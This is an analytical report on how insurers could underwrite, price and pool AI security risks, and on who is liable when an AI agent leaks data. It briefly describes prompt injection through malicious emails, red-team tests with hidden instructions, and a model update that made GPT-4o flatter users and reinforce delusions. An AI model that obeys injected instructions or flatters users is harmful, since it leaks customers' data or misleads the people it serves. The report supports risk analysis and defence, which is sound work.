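In 1982, the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner published nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. The first five are actuarial and concern the losses and what the insurer knows about them. The next two concern the market, and the last two concern law and public policy. Jia and colleagues applied these criteria to generative AI.

| Criterion | What it requires | Concern about generative AI |
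|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance and insurers can predict their rate | Without systematic testing, it is hard to tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss | Insurers can afford the largest loss | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt many services |
| Average loss | The typical loss is moderate | Fines and reputational damage could make it high |
| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to measure | There is little data, and risks differ between uses |
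| Information asymmetry | Customers don't know much more than the insurer | Insurers struggle to check systems and how firms manage them |
| Adequate premiums | Premiums cover costs and customers can afford them | Uncertainty raises prices, especially for small firms |
| Acceptable limits | Customers can buy enough cover | Insurers may offer only low limits |
| Public policy | Cover fits society's values | Insurance might protect harmful uses |
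| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover | Laws on liability, copyright and AI are still changing |

Jia and colleagues rated each criterion as a minimal challenge, some challenge, or a violation of what traditional insurance requires. All the violations are among the five actuarial criteria, so the obstacles they consider most serious are about measuring and bearing the losses. Better data or testing could reduce some of these obstacles.

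CSIS summarizes this verdict inconsistently. It reports that generative AI fails three criteria outright, but gives two different lists of them. Both lists include maximum possible loss and information asymmetry, but one adds loss frequency and the other adds average loss. The original report expects losses to become frequent enough to measure in the medium term, which fits the list with average loss better. CSIS also says in one place that five more criteria are under strain, and in another that all six remaining criteria are.

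The exact count deserves little weight because Jia and colleagues call their ratings subjective and offer them as a basis for discussion. They also rated all generative AI risks together, including copyright claims and misinformation, so the result may be too pessimistic for some security losses and too optimistic for others.

A policy limit caps what an insurer can lose on a single policy, so the insurer in the example can lose at most $2 million even if the company loses $5 million. The maximum possible loss is a much harder problem when one failure causes claims on many policies at once. Information asymmetry matters less if the insurer can test the system before setting the price.

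Leung and colleagues use six criteria instead of nine and apply them to separate groups of AI threats. They place a risk outside conventional insurance if its losses aren't accidental, aren't independent of each other, or result from deliberate acts or carelessness encouraged by the insurance. They treat exclusions as a market response, not as evidence that a risk is uninsurable, because an insurer may exclude a risk only because it hasn't yet worked out a price.

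### What underwriters ask

Underwriters, who decide whether an insurer will cover an applicant and on what terms, usually begin with a questionnaire. For an AI agent, Trout and colleagues suggest asking whether it deals with customers or only with staff, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how often a person checks its work, and how open-ended its tasks are.

They consider questions about the people in charge especially useful. An underwriter might ask who is responsible for AI risk and whether that person can explain a safeguard such as the "rule of two". Under this rule, an agent may do at most two of three things: (1) read untrusted input, (2) access private data, and (3) communicate with outsiders or make important changes. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers agents that could delete or alter data without sending anything out.

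Applicants sometimes give wrong answers, by mistake or on purpose, so underwriters also need evidence. They can ask for logs, a list of the agent's permissions, proof that the company can reverse a bad change, and records of how often employees overrule the agent. Some insurers already ask structured questions about AI. CSIS reports that Beazley's underwriters do so as a condition of cover.

Chubb advises that, before renewing a policy, a company should decide which AI tools employees may use, log how employees use them, check the firms that supply them, and write down who is responsible for AI. It also suggests asking whether any control the insurer expects will become a warranty, which is a promise written into the policy. A company that breaks a warranty can lose its cover. Suppose the company promises that a person will approve every payment, and an employee later switches its AI agent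 to a mode that makes payments without approval. The insurer might then refuse a claim for a payment that nobody approved.

Many underwriters of ordinary cyber insurance now also run automated scans of an applicant's systems from the outside. A scan can find an outdated server, but it is unlikely to reveal whether an AI email assistant can open the company's contracts. In the report by Jia and colleagues, Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine says that insurers can often judge cyber risks from public data, but that most information about a company's AI stays inside the company.

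### Tests, audits and usage data

Testing gives an underwriter information that doesn't depend on past claims. Trout and colleagues describe several kinds of test, which the table applies to the email assistant.

| Test | Example | Use to an insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Give the assistant's model a standard set of tasks | Compares models, but says little about this company |
| Performance evaluation | Have the assistant answer 1,000 typical emails and count the wrong attachments | Estimates how often it fails without an attacker |
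| Red-teaming | Send emails with hidden instructions and try to obtain a contract | Shows how bad a successful attack could be |
| Chaos testing | Give the assistant corrupted results from one of its tools | Shows whether it contains a fault or spreads it |

These tests examine the system a company uses now, while claims data may describe one it has since replaced. The tests can also distinguish between two companies that use the same model with different safeguards. Munich Re already prices its aiSure guarantees partly on the model's measured error rate, according to Jia and colleagues.

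The results of a red-team test are harder to turn into a yearly chance of a claim. In the public competition described earlier, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time. If a company faced ten independent attacks of that quality each year, the chance of at least one success would be about 5%. With 100 attacks, it would be about 39%. The insurer would therefore have to know how often criminals will attack, which the test doesn't measure, and how many successful attacks lead to a loss above the deductible.

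Limits on an agent's permissions are easier to price because they reduce the possible loss even if every attack succeeds. Suppose the company in the example removes the assistant's access to its most sensitive files, so that no loss can exceed $200,000. The premium falls from $30,820 to $13,800, even though the chance of a claim is still 4%. Halving the chance of a claim would save less. Trout and colleagues argue that prices should reflect such differences, with a design like CaMeL, which separates commands from data, earning more credit than a filter that a persistent attacker can beat.

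An audit against a published standard can save an underwriter from checking every safeguard individually. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has its own standard for AI agents, called AIUC-1. Trout and colleagues describe how such an audit could work. The auditor first checks technical safeguards, incident response plans, and legal policies. The company then has time to fix any problems before a second round. Testers repeat the technical tests about every three months, and the auditor repeats the full audit each year. The standard also changes often to cover new attacks.

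Repeated tests help with risks that change during the policy year, provided the insurer can act on the results. If a company fails a test in June and doesn't fix the problem, Trout and colleagues would have the insurer adjust the company's premium or decline to renew its policy. When the same company designs the certificate and sells the insurance, the certificate also needs an outside check, because the company earns money from both. The best evidence for a certificate would be lower claims among certified companies than among similar uncertified ones, but AI insurance is too new for that comparison.

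Insurers could also base prices on how much a company uses AI. Most now use revenue or number of employees as a rough substitute. Trout and colleagues propose getting usage data from model and cloud computing providers, much as some car insurers collect data on driving. The data could include the number of tool calls, the model version, whether safety filters are on, and whether the agent still stops for human approval. In the example of the company that used its assistant four times as much from July, the insurer would see the change within weeks. The data could also reveal confidential details of a customer's business, so some companies may refuse to share it.

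### Published prices, discounts and limits

Insurers that sell AI cover often publish their limits but rarely their prices. Specialist policies have limits of $25–50 million, but AI developers may get more cover through a private arrangement. CSIS cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, at a premium that is not public.

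Discounts are also mostly unknown. Trout and colleagues give examples from other kinds of insurance:

- Cyber insurers offer up to 25% off for excellent security.
- Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% according to the findings of safety engineers.
- Insurers of American anaesthetists offered 15–25% off to those who adopted recommended safety practices.

No insurer appears to have published a standard discount for passing a red-team test or an AIUC-1 audit.

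A discount may not be enough to pay for the tests. In the invented example, 25% off the premium would save the company $7,705 a year, but Currat and colleagues cite a price of $20,000 to $120,000 for one traditional penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems. For a small policy, a single test could cost more than the whole premium. They also cite a prediction that AI could bring the cost of such tests close to zero. Until tests become much cheaper, thorough testing makes financial sense mainly for large policies, or for a product whose developer can test it once for many customers.

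Surveys of what customers would pay aren't enough to set the price either. More than two thirds of respondents to a survey by Jia and colleagues said they would pay at least 10% more for insurance that covered generative AI. The researchers call this surprisingly high and urge caution. Respondents don't have to spend the money, and a 10% increase might not cover the expected claims.

### Pricing by customer, task and action log

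Xu and colleagues argue that insurers shouldn't charge one price for an AI product, because the same agent can be harmless at one company and ruinous at another. They propose pricing each job based on the customer, the task and the log of the agent's actions, called a trace.

The method gives each action in the log a score based on how many systems or records it could affect, how uncertain the agent is, when it happens during the job, and how clearly someone could prove from the log that the agent caused a loss. It multiplies this score by a measure of how hard the action is to undo. Reading a file scores zero, while permanently deleting one scores highly. It then combines the scores with the value of the customer's data and systems, the deductible and the limit to estimate the expected payout.

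In one worked example, an agent repairs a program and then updates a live database. Eight of its ten actions, such as reading files and running tests, score zero. The estimated chance of failure is 5.9% before the update, rises to 22.6% when the agent overwrites live records without a trial run, and ends at 22.1%. With a possible loss of $29,200, the expected loss is $6,453 and the premium is $12,324.

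Few companies would pay $12,324 to insure one routine database job, yet the premium may be too low under the researchers' formula. They put the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes at about $18,300. But if the job fails 22.1% of the time at an average cost of $29,200, the worst 5% of outcomes must cost at least $29,200 on average. Correcting this would raise the premium to about $15,600. The example is more convincing as a way to decide when to stop an agent and ask a person than as a way to set a premium.

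Xu and colleagues tested the pricing method on 25,000 simulated jobs. When they charged every customer the same price for the product, the average gap between the price and the job's true expected loss was $17,700. The gap fell to $569 when they based prices on the customer, task and log. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, while some customers with financial agents underpaid by up to $55,000. This led to adverse selection in the simulation, as low-risk customers left.

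They also applied controls to 1,000 real logs from SWE-smith, a collection of software tasks for coding agents. More accurate prices did not reduce the worst losses, because a premium only changes who pays. Human review of jobs where the expected saving exceeded the cost of the review reduced CVaR95 by 72%, to about $3,100, and covered 18.8% of jobs. A simpler rule that stopped the agent whenever it used a dangerous type of tool required reviews of 25.7% of jobs and left CVaR95 at about $5,000.

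Both tests use synthetic losses, which limits what they can prove. In the simulated portfolio, the software gave each job a hidden chance of failure, then generated the log's risk scores from that chance with a little random noise, so a pricing method that uses those scores was bound to do well. The scores ranked simulated jobs almost perfectly by risk, but they did much worse on 5,000 real coding logs. There, they would rate a failed job as riskier than a successful one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

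The 1,000 logs record what real coding agents did, but Xu and colleagues assigned the customers and calculated the losses. They also assumed how much of each loss a review would prevent, rather than stopping agents and measuring the money saved. Expert reviewers left 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible, but the reviewers had no insurance claims to compare with the dollar amounts. The researchers acknowledge this and present their results as a comparison of pricing policies, not as rates an insurer could charge.

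The method also needs many logs from agents that do similar work with similar permissions. It might suit the email assistant if the company used the assistant only to answer suppliers, but it wouldn't suit an agent that can take on any task, because the insurer would have no comparable history. Insurers normally set a premium before the work begins, so they would have to use logs from past jobs, which become less useful whenever the company changes the model.

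### How competition changes the price

An insurer's model produces what actuaries call the technical premium. Currat and colleagues explain that the market price also depends on competitors, the cost of reinsurance, and how much risk insurers want to take. In a soft market, insurers have plenty of money to put at risk and compete by lowering prices. In a hard market, often after heavy losses, they raise prices, reduce coverage limits and demand better security. A company's premium can therefore change sharply even if its own systems stay the same.

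Suppose a rival offers the company in the example the same policy for $20,000. The first insurer still expects to pay $13,400 in claims, so if it matches the offer, it has $6,600 left for expenses, profit and bad years instead of $17,420. In most years this customer will make no claim, so the lower price will look like a good decision until there is a large loss.

The part of the premium that pays for bad years is especially easy to cut, because an insurer can go a long time without needing it. Xu and colleagues simulated insurers that had no outside money or reinsurance. Premiums covered claims and administrative costs in 23.8% of the simulations with λ at 0.3 and in 79.8% with λ at 1.0, but fewer customers bought the insurance at the higher value. Both values are much higher than the 0.05 in the earlier example, but the simulated jobs had invented losses, so the results don't show what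 a real insurer should charge.

Scarce data makes underpricing more likely. If ten insurers estimate the same risk, some will guess too high and others too low. The customer will usually choose one of the cheapest policies, so the insurer that wins the business tends to be one that underestimated the risk. This error is likely to be larger when estimates vary more, and they probably vary more for AI agents than for established kinds of insurance.

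Results can differ widely between cyber insurers. The loss ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer spends on claims, sometimes including legal costs. In the invented example, it would average 43%. Trout and colleagues compared the quarter of large American cyber insurers with the lowest loss ratios to the quarter with the highest. The gap between them grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during a surge in ransomware, then narrowed as insurers raised their premiums. The researchers credit the best results partly to choosing customers carefully, though luck can also matter when a few large claims make up much of the cost.

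AI insurance competes with silent AI cover, for which customers pay nothing extra. More than 60% of the medium-sized and large companies surveyed by Jia and colleagues believed that their existing policies already covered generative AI risks. Such a company has little reason to pay $30,820 for a separate policy, even if that is a fair price. Insurers can charge openly for the risk only if they exclude it from other policies or add it to them at a stated price. The first insurer to do so may lose customers to the others.

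## What happens if one AI failure hits thousands of policyholders?

Accumulation risk is the chance that one event causes claims from many policyholders at once. For office fires this risk is small, because a fire at one company is rarely connected to a fire at another. But companies whose AI agents run on the same model, or in the same data centres, could all suffer a loss on the same day.

### Why pooling stops working

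Suppose an insurer fully covers 1,000 companies against AI failures, and each company has a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year, or $10 million. The total would typically vary from that by about $3.1 million (the standard deviation). Even a one-in-200-year total would be only about $19 million.

If there is also a 1% chance each year that a shared model fails and costs 30% of the companies $1 million each, the average annual cost rises only a little, to $12.9 million (99% of $10 million plus 1% of $300 million). But the standard deviation rises to about $29 million, because roughly one year in 100 costs $300 million.

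If losses are independent, an insurer can make its results more predictable by selling more policies. The table shows the standard deviation divided by the number of policies.

| Policies | Independent losses only | With the shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $9,950 | $30,800 |
| 1,000 | $3,150 | $29,100 |
| 10,000 | $995 | $28,900 |
| 100,000 | $315 | $28,900 |

With the shared failure, adding policyholders almost immediately stops reducing the risk per policy. In the general formula from Xu and colleagues, the standard deviation per policy never falls below d × √(q(1 − q)), where q is the probability of a shared failure and d is the difference between a policyholder's average loss in a year with the failure and in a year without it. Here q is 0.01 and d is $290,000, so the minimum is about $28,900.

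The insurer also needs far more capital. European rules generally require insurers to hold enough to survive a one-in-200-year loss, which in the example rises from $19 million to about $300 million. If investors want a 10% return on the extra $281 million, that adds about $28,000 a year to each premium, more than twice the $12,900 in expected claims. Few customers would pay that. Leung and colleagues reach the same conclusion about foundation models in general, and consider failures that hit many policyholders at once the only truly new insurability problem among the AI threats they studied. None of the 26 products in their study covers such a failure.

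### How many companies depend on the same few models

Trout and colleagues write that three foundation model providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80% of AI deployments. They cite *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. The report gives Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, or 88% together.

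These percentages are estimated shares of what companies spend on access to models, not shares of deployments. Tully and colleagues based them on a November 2025 survey of 495 decision-makers in the United States and weighted the answers by each company's scale. A software firm's heavy spending on one coding agent can therefore outweigh the spending on dozens of small chatbots. Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic.

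The shares can change quickly. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* put the same three companies at 32%, 25% and 20%, or 77% together. A survey by another investor, a16z's *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, ranks OpenAI first, with 78% of companies using its models in production and 44% using Anthropic's, so at least 22% use both. The surveys differ on which provider leads, but both show a few providers dominating.

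The largest provider's share is a better guide to the size of a single event than the combined share, which probably overstates it because the three providers wouldn't normally fail on the same day. The size also depends on the type of system affected. Tully and colleagues classed only 16% of large companies' deployments as true agents, so a fault that made agents delete data would have affected far fewer systems than an outage.

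Cloud computing is also concentrated. According to Currat and colleagues, Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply over 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure, and each had a significant outage in 2025. Two policyholders may buy AI products from different vendors without knowing that the products run on the same model in the same cloud. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues wrote that nobody systematically tracked how many AI agents relied on each provider, cloud or tool.

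### Events that could cause many claims at once

If a model provider has an outage, its customers may lose income. A short outage may cause few claims, because many developers keep a backup connection to another provider and cyber policies commonly cover lost income only after an outage has lasted several hours. A long outage would be worse, particularly if thousands of applications switched to the same backup and overloaded it.

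A flawed update could do more damage because the affected systems would keep running. In 2025, OpenAI changed its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then reversed the change about a week later because many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. An update that accidentally made a model more willing to obey instructions in emails could reach thousands of companies just as easily. They might not notice until data had leaked, and switching to a backup provider would then be too late.

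An attacker could also tamper with a model before companies use it, or find one text that makes every copy misbehave. Security researchers discovered a flaw that could have leaked customer records from every AI agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce product. Trout and colleagues note that researchers, not criminals, found most of the known flaws in widely used AI applications. They know of only trial versions of broader attacks, such as prompt injections that spread between agents or poisoned data that reaches several developers. They argue that frequently rebuilding AI systems limits how long a hidden flaw can survive, though it also gives developers more chances to introduce one.

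Companies that don't use AI could also be hit together. Currat and colleagues warn that attackers with a model like Claude Mythos Preview could exploit one flaw in widely used software at thousands of companies at once. When they wrote in June 2026, 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched.

Large groups of agents may also fail in ways that no single agent would. Trading programs have caused sudden market crashes by reacting to each other's sales, and purchasing agents might react to each other in a similar way. Trout and colleagues guess that no more than 50 people in the world study such failures full time. These failures are especially hard to insure because they may have no single fault or starting time that a policy could specify.

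### The CrowdStrike outage and insurers' scenarios

The closest large example is an accident in ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The modelling firm CyberCube estimated the insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion, and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated them at $300 million to $1 billion.

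Those estimates amount to 2–10% of worldwide cyber premiums for 2024, so the industry could absorb the loss. But the update crashed less than 1% of all Windows computers and didn't destroy their data. Currat and colleagues describe counterfactual analysis, in which modellers take a real event and change its duration or the number of systems affected. A similar failure ten times as costly as CyberCube's upper estimate would cost insurers $15 billion, about a full year of cyber premiums.

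Insurers have modelled cloud failures for years. In 2018, Lloyd's and the modelling firm AIR Worldwide estimated that a three-to-six-day outage at a leading cloud provider would cause $1.5–2.8 billion of insured losses in the United States. That figure is out of date because companies now depend on the cloud much more. In 2022, the UK regulator stress-tested insurers against a cloud outage, a mass theft of data and a widespread ransomware attack. Bermuda's regulator also requires cyber insurers to test themselves against similar severe events.

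Such tests can show how much an insurer would lose, but not how likely the event is. After its 2022 test, the UK regulator urged insurers to work towards agreement on how likely extreme losses are. Three vendors supply the main cyber catastrophe models. These models simulate many possible events and can produce different results for the same policies. Trout and colleagues found no comparable effort to model failures across large numbers of AI agents. They want insurers and regulators to develop AI scenarios with estimated losses, as a UK parliamentary committee had urged in January 2026.

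### Exclusions, sub-limits and a mix of providers

Insurers currently control this risk mainly by excluding large failures at AI providers and keeping limits in the tens of millions of dollars. In the invented example, a $100,000 sub-limit for provider failures would reduce the insurer's loss in the shared event from $300 million to $30 million. The insurer could then cover independent losses at a reasonable price, but its customers would bear the other $270 million.

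Exclusions can also cause disputes over fault. If an agent leaks data after a model update, the insurer may blame the provider, while the policyholder blames its own badly chosen permissions because the policy covers that mistake. Trout and colleagues consider such an exclusion practically unenforceable without logs detailed enough to establish the cause.

If insurers wait for a disaster before adding exclusions, they may make the economic damage worse. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism. Builders and airlines could no longer meet the insurance requirements in their loans, so major construction projects stopped and planes stayed on the ground. The attacks destroyed about $42 billion of property in 2026 dollars, but total losses, including lost economic output, came to about $150 billion. Consumers' fear, rather than the insurers' withdrawal,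 seems to have caused most of the extra loss. Trout and colleagues still favour excluding AI catastrophes now, while customers have time to find other protection.

An insurer can reduce accumulation without cutting cover by choosing customers that use different providers. Suppose a third of the companies in the example use each of three providers, and each provider has a separate 1% chance of the same failure. The average yearly cost is still $12.9 million, but a failure at one provider costs about $100 million instead of $300 million, and the standard deviation falls from $29 million to $17 million. This seems a sensible first step, but the insurer has to know which model each customer's software runs on, and spreading customers across providers doesn't help if all three models share a weakness. Customers can diversify too, but Leung and colleagues warn that a second provider helps only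 if the company can switch to it in practice.

Insurers can pass some of the risk to reinsurers, but losses may then build up at the reinsurers instead. The five largest reinsurers accounted for 62% of cyber premiums in 2025, according to a broker's report that Currat and colleagues cite. A worldwide AI failure would bring those reinsurers claims from many insurers at once. Insurers could instead form a pool to share claims from a named provider's failure. Leung and colleagues think it would be hard to define who belongs in such a pool, since companies in every industry use AI.

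### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond lets an insurer raise money from investors instead of relying on reinsurers. The insurer in the example might sell $200 million of bonds and put the proceeds in a trust. If the shared failure happens, the trust pays the money to the insurer. If it doesn't happen before the bond matures, investors get their money back and keep the interest, which is higher than on ordinary bonds because they might lose their whole investment.

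Bond investors have far more money than the insurance industry, and the insurer doesn't have to worry that they will refuse to pay, because the cash is already in the trust. But setting aside the full amount makes this protection expensive. Trout and colleagues estimate that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Currat and colleagues report that vehicles in Bermuda issued $670 million of such protection in 2023 and describe these arrangements as largely untested for a widespread cyber event.

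The main difficulty for AI is deciding when the bond should pay. For a hurricane, the contract can use a measured wind speed. For an AI provider, it might use the length of an outage, but a long outage could cost customers little, while a model could leak their data without going offline. The insurer could then have huge claims and receive nothing from the bond. According to Leung and colleagues, no such bond exists for AI because there is no accepted trigger for payment. A bond could instead pay according to actual claims, but investors would have to wait for insurers to add up the losses.

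Some researchers also hope that bond prices would show how likely investors think an AI catastrophe is. Trout and colleagues doubt that these prices would be a good estimate of the risk, because AI developers know much more about their models than investors do.

### A mutual for model developers

AI developers could each pay into a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, which would compensate the victims if a member's model caused a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues credit Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual for American nuclear plant operators, with helping the industry regulate itself, because members who pay for each other's accidents have a reason to inspect each other's plants. An AI mutual could also fund safety research that no developer wants to pay for alone.

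The biggest weakness of an AI mutual would be its small membership. If three companies receive most of the spending on models, a catastrophe at one of them could use up everything the mutual has saved. Competitors would also have to tell each other about dangerous flaws, which they may be reluctant to do. A mutual might still be useful for losses its members could jointly afford, especially if it bought reinsurance for larger ones.

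Leung and colleagues discuss a different kind of mutual, for companies in one industry that use AI in similar ways. It could have many more members and set security rules for them. But if the members all use the same foundation model, the mutual has the same accumulation problem as any other insurer.

### Government backstops

A government backstop pays part of the losses that private insurers can't afford. The United States created one for terrorism in 2002 through the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA). Insurers must offer terrorism cover to business customers. If an attack costs the industry more than $200 million, each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance in the programme. The government then pays 80% of the rest, until total losses reach $100 billion.

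If the same rules applied to AI failures and the insurer in the example had collected $20 million in premiums, it would pay the first $4 million of losses from the shared failure and 20% of the remaining $296 million. Its total would be about $63 million instead of $300 million. TRIA itself wouldn't cover a faulty update, because it applies only to deliberate acts that the government certifies as terrorism.

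The Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents, requires more from the industry. As Trout and colleagues describe it, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, nuclear companies jointly cover about the next $13 billion, and the government covers losses beyond that. An AI version could make model developers pay for the middle layer, which would give them the same reason to monitor each other as a mutual insurer would.

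Critics object that backstops subsidise risk. Under TRIA, insurers pay nothing in advance for the government's protection, so they can sell cover for less than its full cost. An AI backstop on those terms could encourage developers to release risky models and give insurers less reason to care whether all their customers use the same provider. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that TRIA has created moral hazard. Leung and colleagues compare six remedies, rate a government backstop the worst for moral hazard, and say it would need deductibles and rules against free-riding.

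Supporters reply that governments already provide a hidden backstop, because they would probably rescue important industries after a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues argue that an explicit promise lets the government demand something in return, such as premiums or better security. This is a good argument for charging developers and insurers in advance, but a weaker one for copying TRIA, which recovers money only afterwards, through surcharges on business insurance policies. Even a paid backstop wouldn't stop a future government from offering an additional rescue.

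Trout and colleagues also point out that Price-Anderson has earned the US government a modest net revenue. That doesn't prove the government charged enough, because a backstop for rare disasters makes money until one happens, and no American nuclear accident has used up even the private insurers' layer. The right price for an AI backstop would be even harder to estimate, although governments could use results from their own classified tests of AI models.

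A backstop also makes more sense for the largest losses. Trout and colleagues believe private markets could handle catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain, but not those above roughly $50 billion. The CrowdStrike outage cost far less than that, so it is weak evidence that AI security failures need government insurance. The case for a backstop depends on much larger events that have not yet happened. Leung and colleagues expect a backstop to be the last of their six remedies to appear, because no AI failure has yet forced governments to act. Even after the 2001 attacks, Congress took more than 14 months to pass TRIA.

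## Who is liable when an AI system is hacked or causes a breach?

A liability insurer pays only what its policyholder legally owes to other people, so even a generous policy pays nothing for a loss that the law leaves the victim to bear.

Suppose the malicious email described earlier makes a company's AI assistant send 10,000 customers' records to an outsider. The company pays a software vendor for a subscription to the assistant, and the vendor pays a model developer for the underlying foundation model. The breach costs the company $2 million, including $800,000 for customers' claims. One customer loses $3,000 when a fraudster uses her details.

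A hacker who causes a breach has broken the law and owes compensation, but victims can rarely identify hackers or collect from them, so they usually sue the businesses involved, often more than one. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) describes a suit over the theft of OpenAI users' names, email addresses and other data in November 2025. The plaintiff sued both OpenAI and its vendor Mixpanel, alleging that they violated common-law duties, California law and an implied contract to protect users' information.

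### What the company can recover under its contract

The company's most obvious claim is against the vendor, but software contracts usually restrict it. A disclaimer states that the vendor doesn't promise a secure or error-free product. A liability cap limits the total the vendor can owe, often to the fees for the past 12 months. Many contracts also rule out claims for lost profits.

OpenAI's terms of use for individuals, effective December 2024, offer its services "as is" and cap its liability at $100 or the user's payments over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Business contracts also commonly cap liability at 12 months of payments. If the company pays the vendor $60,000 a year, such a cap would let it recover at most 3% of its $2 million loss. The vendor's contract with the developer probably has a similar cap, so the developer would pay little or nothing.

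An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that other people bring. Several model developers indemnify business customers against copyright claims, but those indemnities don't cover data leaks. A large buyer can often negotiate an indemnity for data breaches, or a higher cap on the vendor's liability for them. If a company pays $60,000 a year, a cap of five times the annual fees would let it recover up to $300,000. Small firms mostly have to accept the standard terms, which may require them to indemnify the vendor against claims over how they used the product.

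Courts in many places won't enforce a liability cap in cases of deliberate wrongdoing, and some won't enforce one in cases of gross negligence. A cap also binds only the parties to the contract. The customer who lost $3,000 never agreed to the vendor's terms, so she can still sue the vendor or the developer for negligence.

### Negligence

The customer has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. She has a good argument that the company owed her a duty, because it collected her data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that an employer that collected its employees' data had a duty to use reasonable care to protect it. A duty is harder to establish against the model developer, which may not have known that the company existed.

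American courts sometimes judge reasonable care with a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this test, a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. In the earlier pricing example, removing the assistant's access to the most sensitive files would have cut the company's expected loss from $27,200 to $8,000 a year. Leaving the access in place was therefore careless if removing it would have cost less than $19,200 a year in extra work. Customers' uncompensated losses also count, which would justify spending more.

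The vendor would struggle to argue that a filter was enough, since Nasr and colleagues have shown publicly how often persistent attackers beat filters. The developer has a better defence because no known training method stops every injected instruction. Selling a model that sometimes fails therefore isn't careless in itself, particularly if the developer warned the vendor.

Defendants may also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that an AI system's autonomy hides the intent and foresight on which legal responsibility usually depends. When a user gives a general instruction and the system chooses the steps, no person has chosen the step that causes harm. The paper proposes that courts examine how the system pursued its goals, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, and treat the answers as evidence about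 the people who built and used it. A diagram of causes would then help courts divide the blame among developers, deployers and users.

This approach could help when several agents interact, but a court probably wouldn't need it for the malicious email. Negligence generally requires that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not every step that led to it. Prompt injection is first on OWASP's list of risks, so a vendor would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

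Defendants also often argue that a criminal's deliberate act, not their own carelessness, caused the loss. The argument is weak when the crime is exactly what the defendant should have guarded against, as when a hotel gives a stranger the key to a guest's room. Even so, some US states let a jury assign part of the blame to the criminal and make each defendant pay only its own share. If the jury put 60% of the blame on the outsider, the customer would collect $1,200 of her $3,000 loss.

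The hardest obstacle is often the economic loss rule, which restricts negligence claims for lost money when nobody suffered an injury or property damage. Courts worry that a single mistake could otherwise lead to almost unlimited claims. In *Dittman*, the court let the employees sue despite the rule. In another 2018 case, a federal appeals court rejected banks' claims against the grocery chain Schnucks over a theft of card data. The banks had paid to replace cards and reimburse fraudulent charges, but the court limited them to the remedies in their payment card contracts. The company in the example would probably face the same objection if it sued the vendor for negligence to get around the cap.

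### Data-protection law

Data-protection law gives the customer a more direct claim. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can claim compensation for financial loss or distress caused by a firm's violation of the regulation. In a December 2023 ruling on a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation in charge of the data has to prove that its security was appropriate. The court also held that a well-founded fear that the data will be misused can count as damage.

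In the example, the company is the "controller" because it decides why and how to use the records. The vendor is probably a "processor", which handles data on the controller's behalf and is liable only if it breaks its own duties or the controller's instructions. If both are responsible, the customer can recover the full amount from either one. The company can't escape liability just by blaming the hacker or its own software. The same rules would apply if the assistant had sent the file to the wrong person by mistake.

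California's privacy law lets consumers claim damages within a fixed range without proving a financial loss. The range was originally $100 to $750 per person per incident and has since risen with inflation. If all 10,000 customers were Californians, the original amounts would total $1 million to $7.5 million, more than the $800,000 assumed above. The customers would have to show that the company failed to maintain reasonable security and that the file contained a kind of data the law lists, such as Social Security numbers. In federal court, they would also have to show a concrete injury, which is easier for the customer who lost $3,000 than for people who only worry about fraud.

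Under both laws, the company is the easiest defendant for customers to sue, but the liability cap in its contract with the vendor keeps it from recovering much of the cost. Its own insurance may therefore matter more than its right to sue others.

### Whether American law treats AI as a product

Product liability lets a person injured by a defective product sue its maker without having a contract with the maker, and sometimes without proving carelessness. American courts developed these rules for physical goods. Mukherjee and Chang cite an influential summary of the law that refers to "tangible personal property", which doesn't obviously include an AI model running in a data centre.

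Courts have started to look at the type of defect. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that the Character.AI chatbot app was a product for claims about its design, rather than claims about the ideas in the chatbot's messages. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, alleging strict liability, negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

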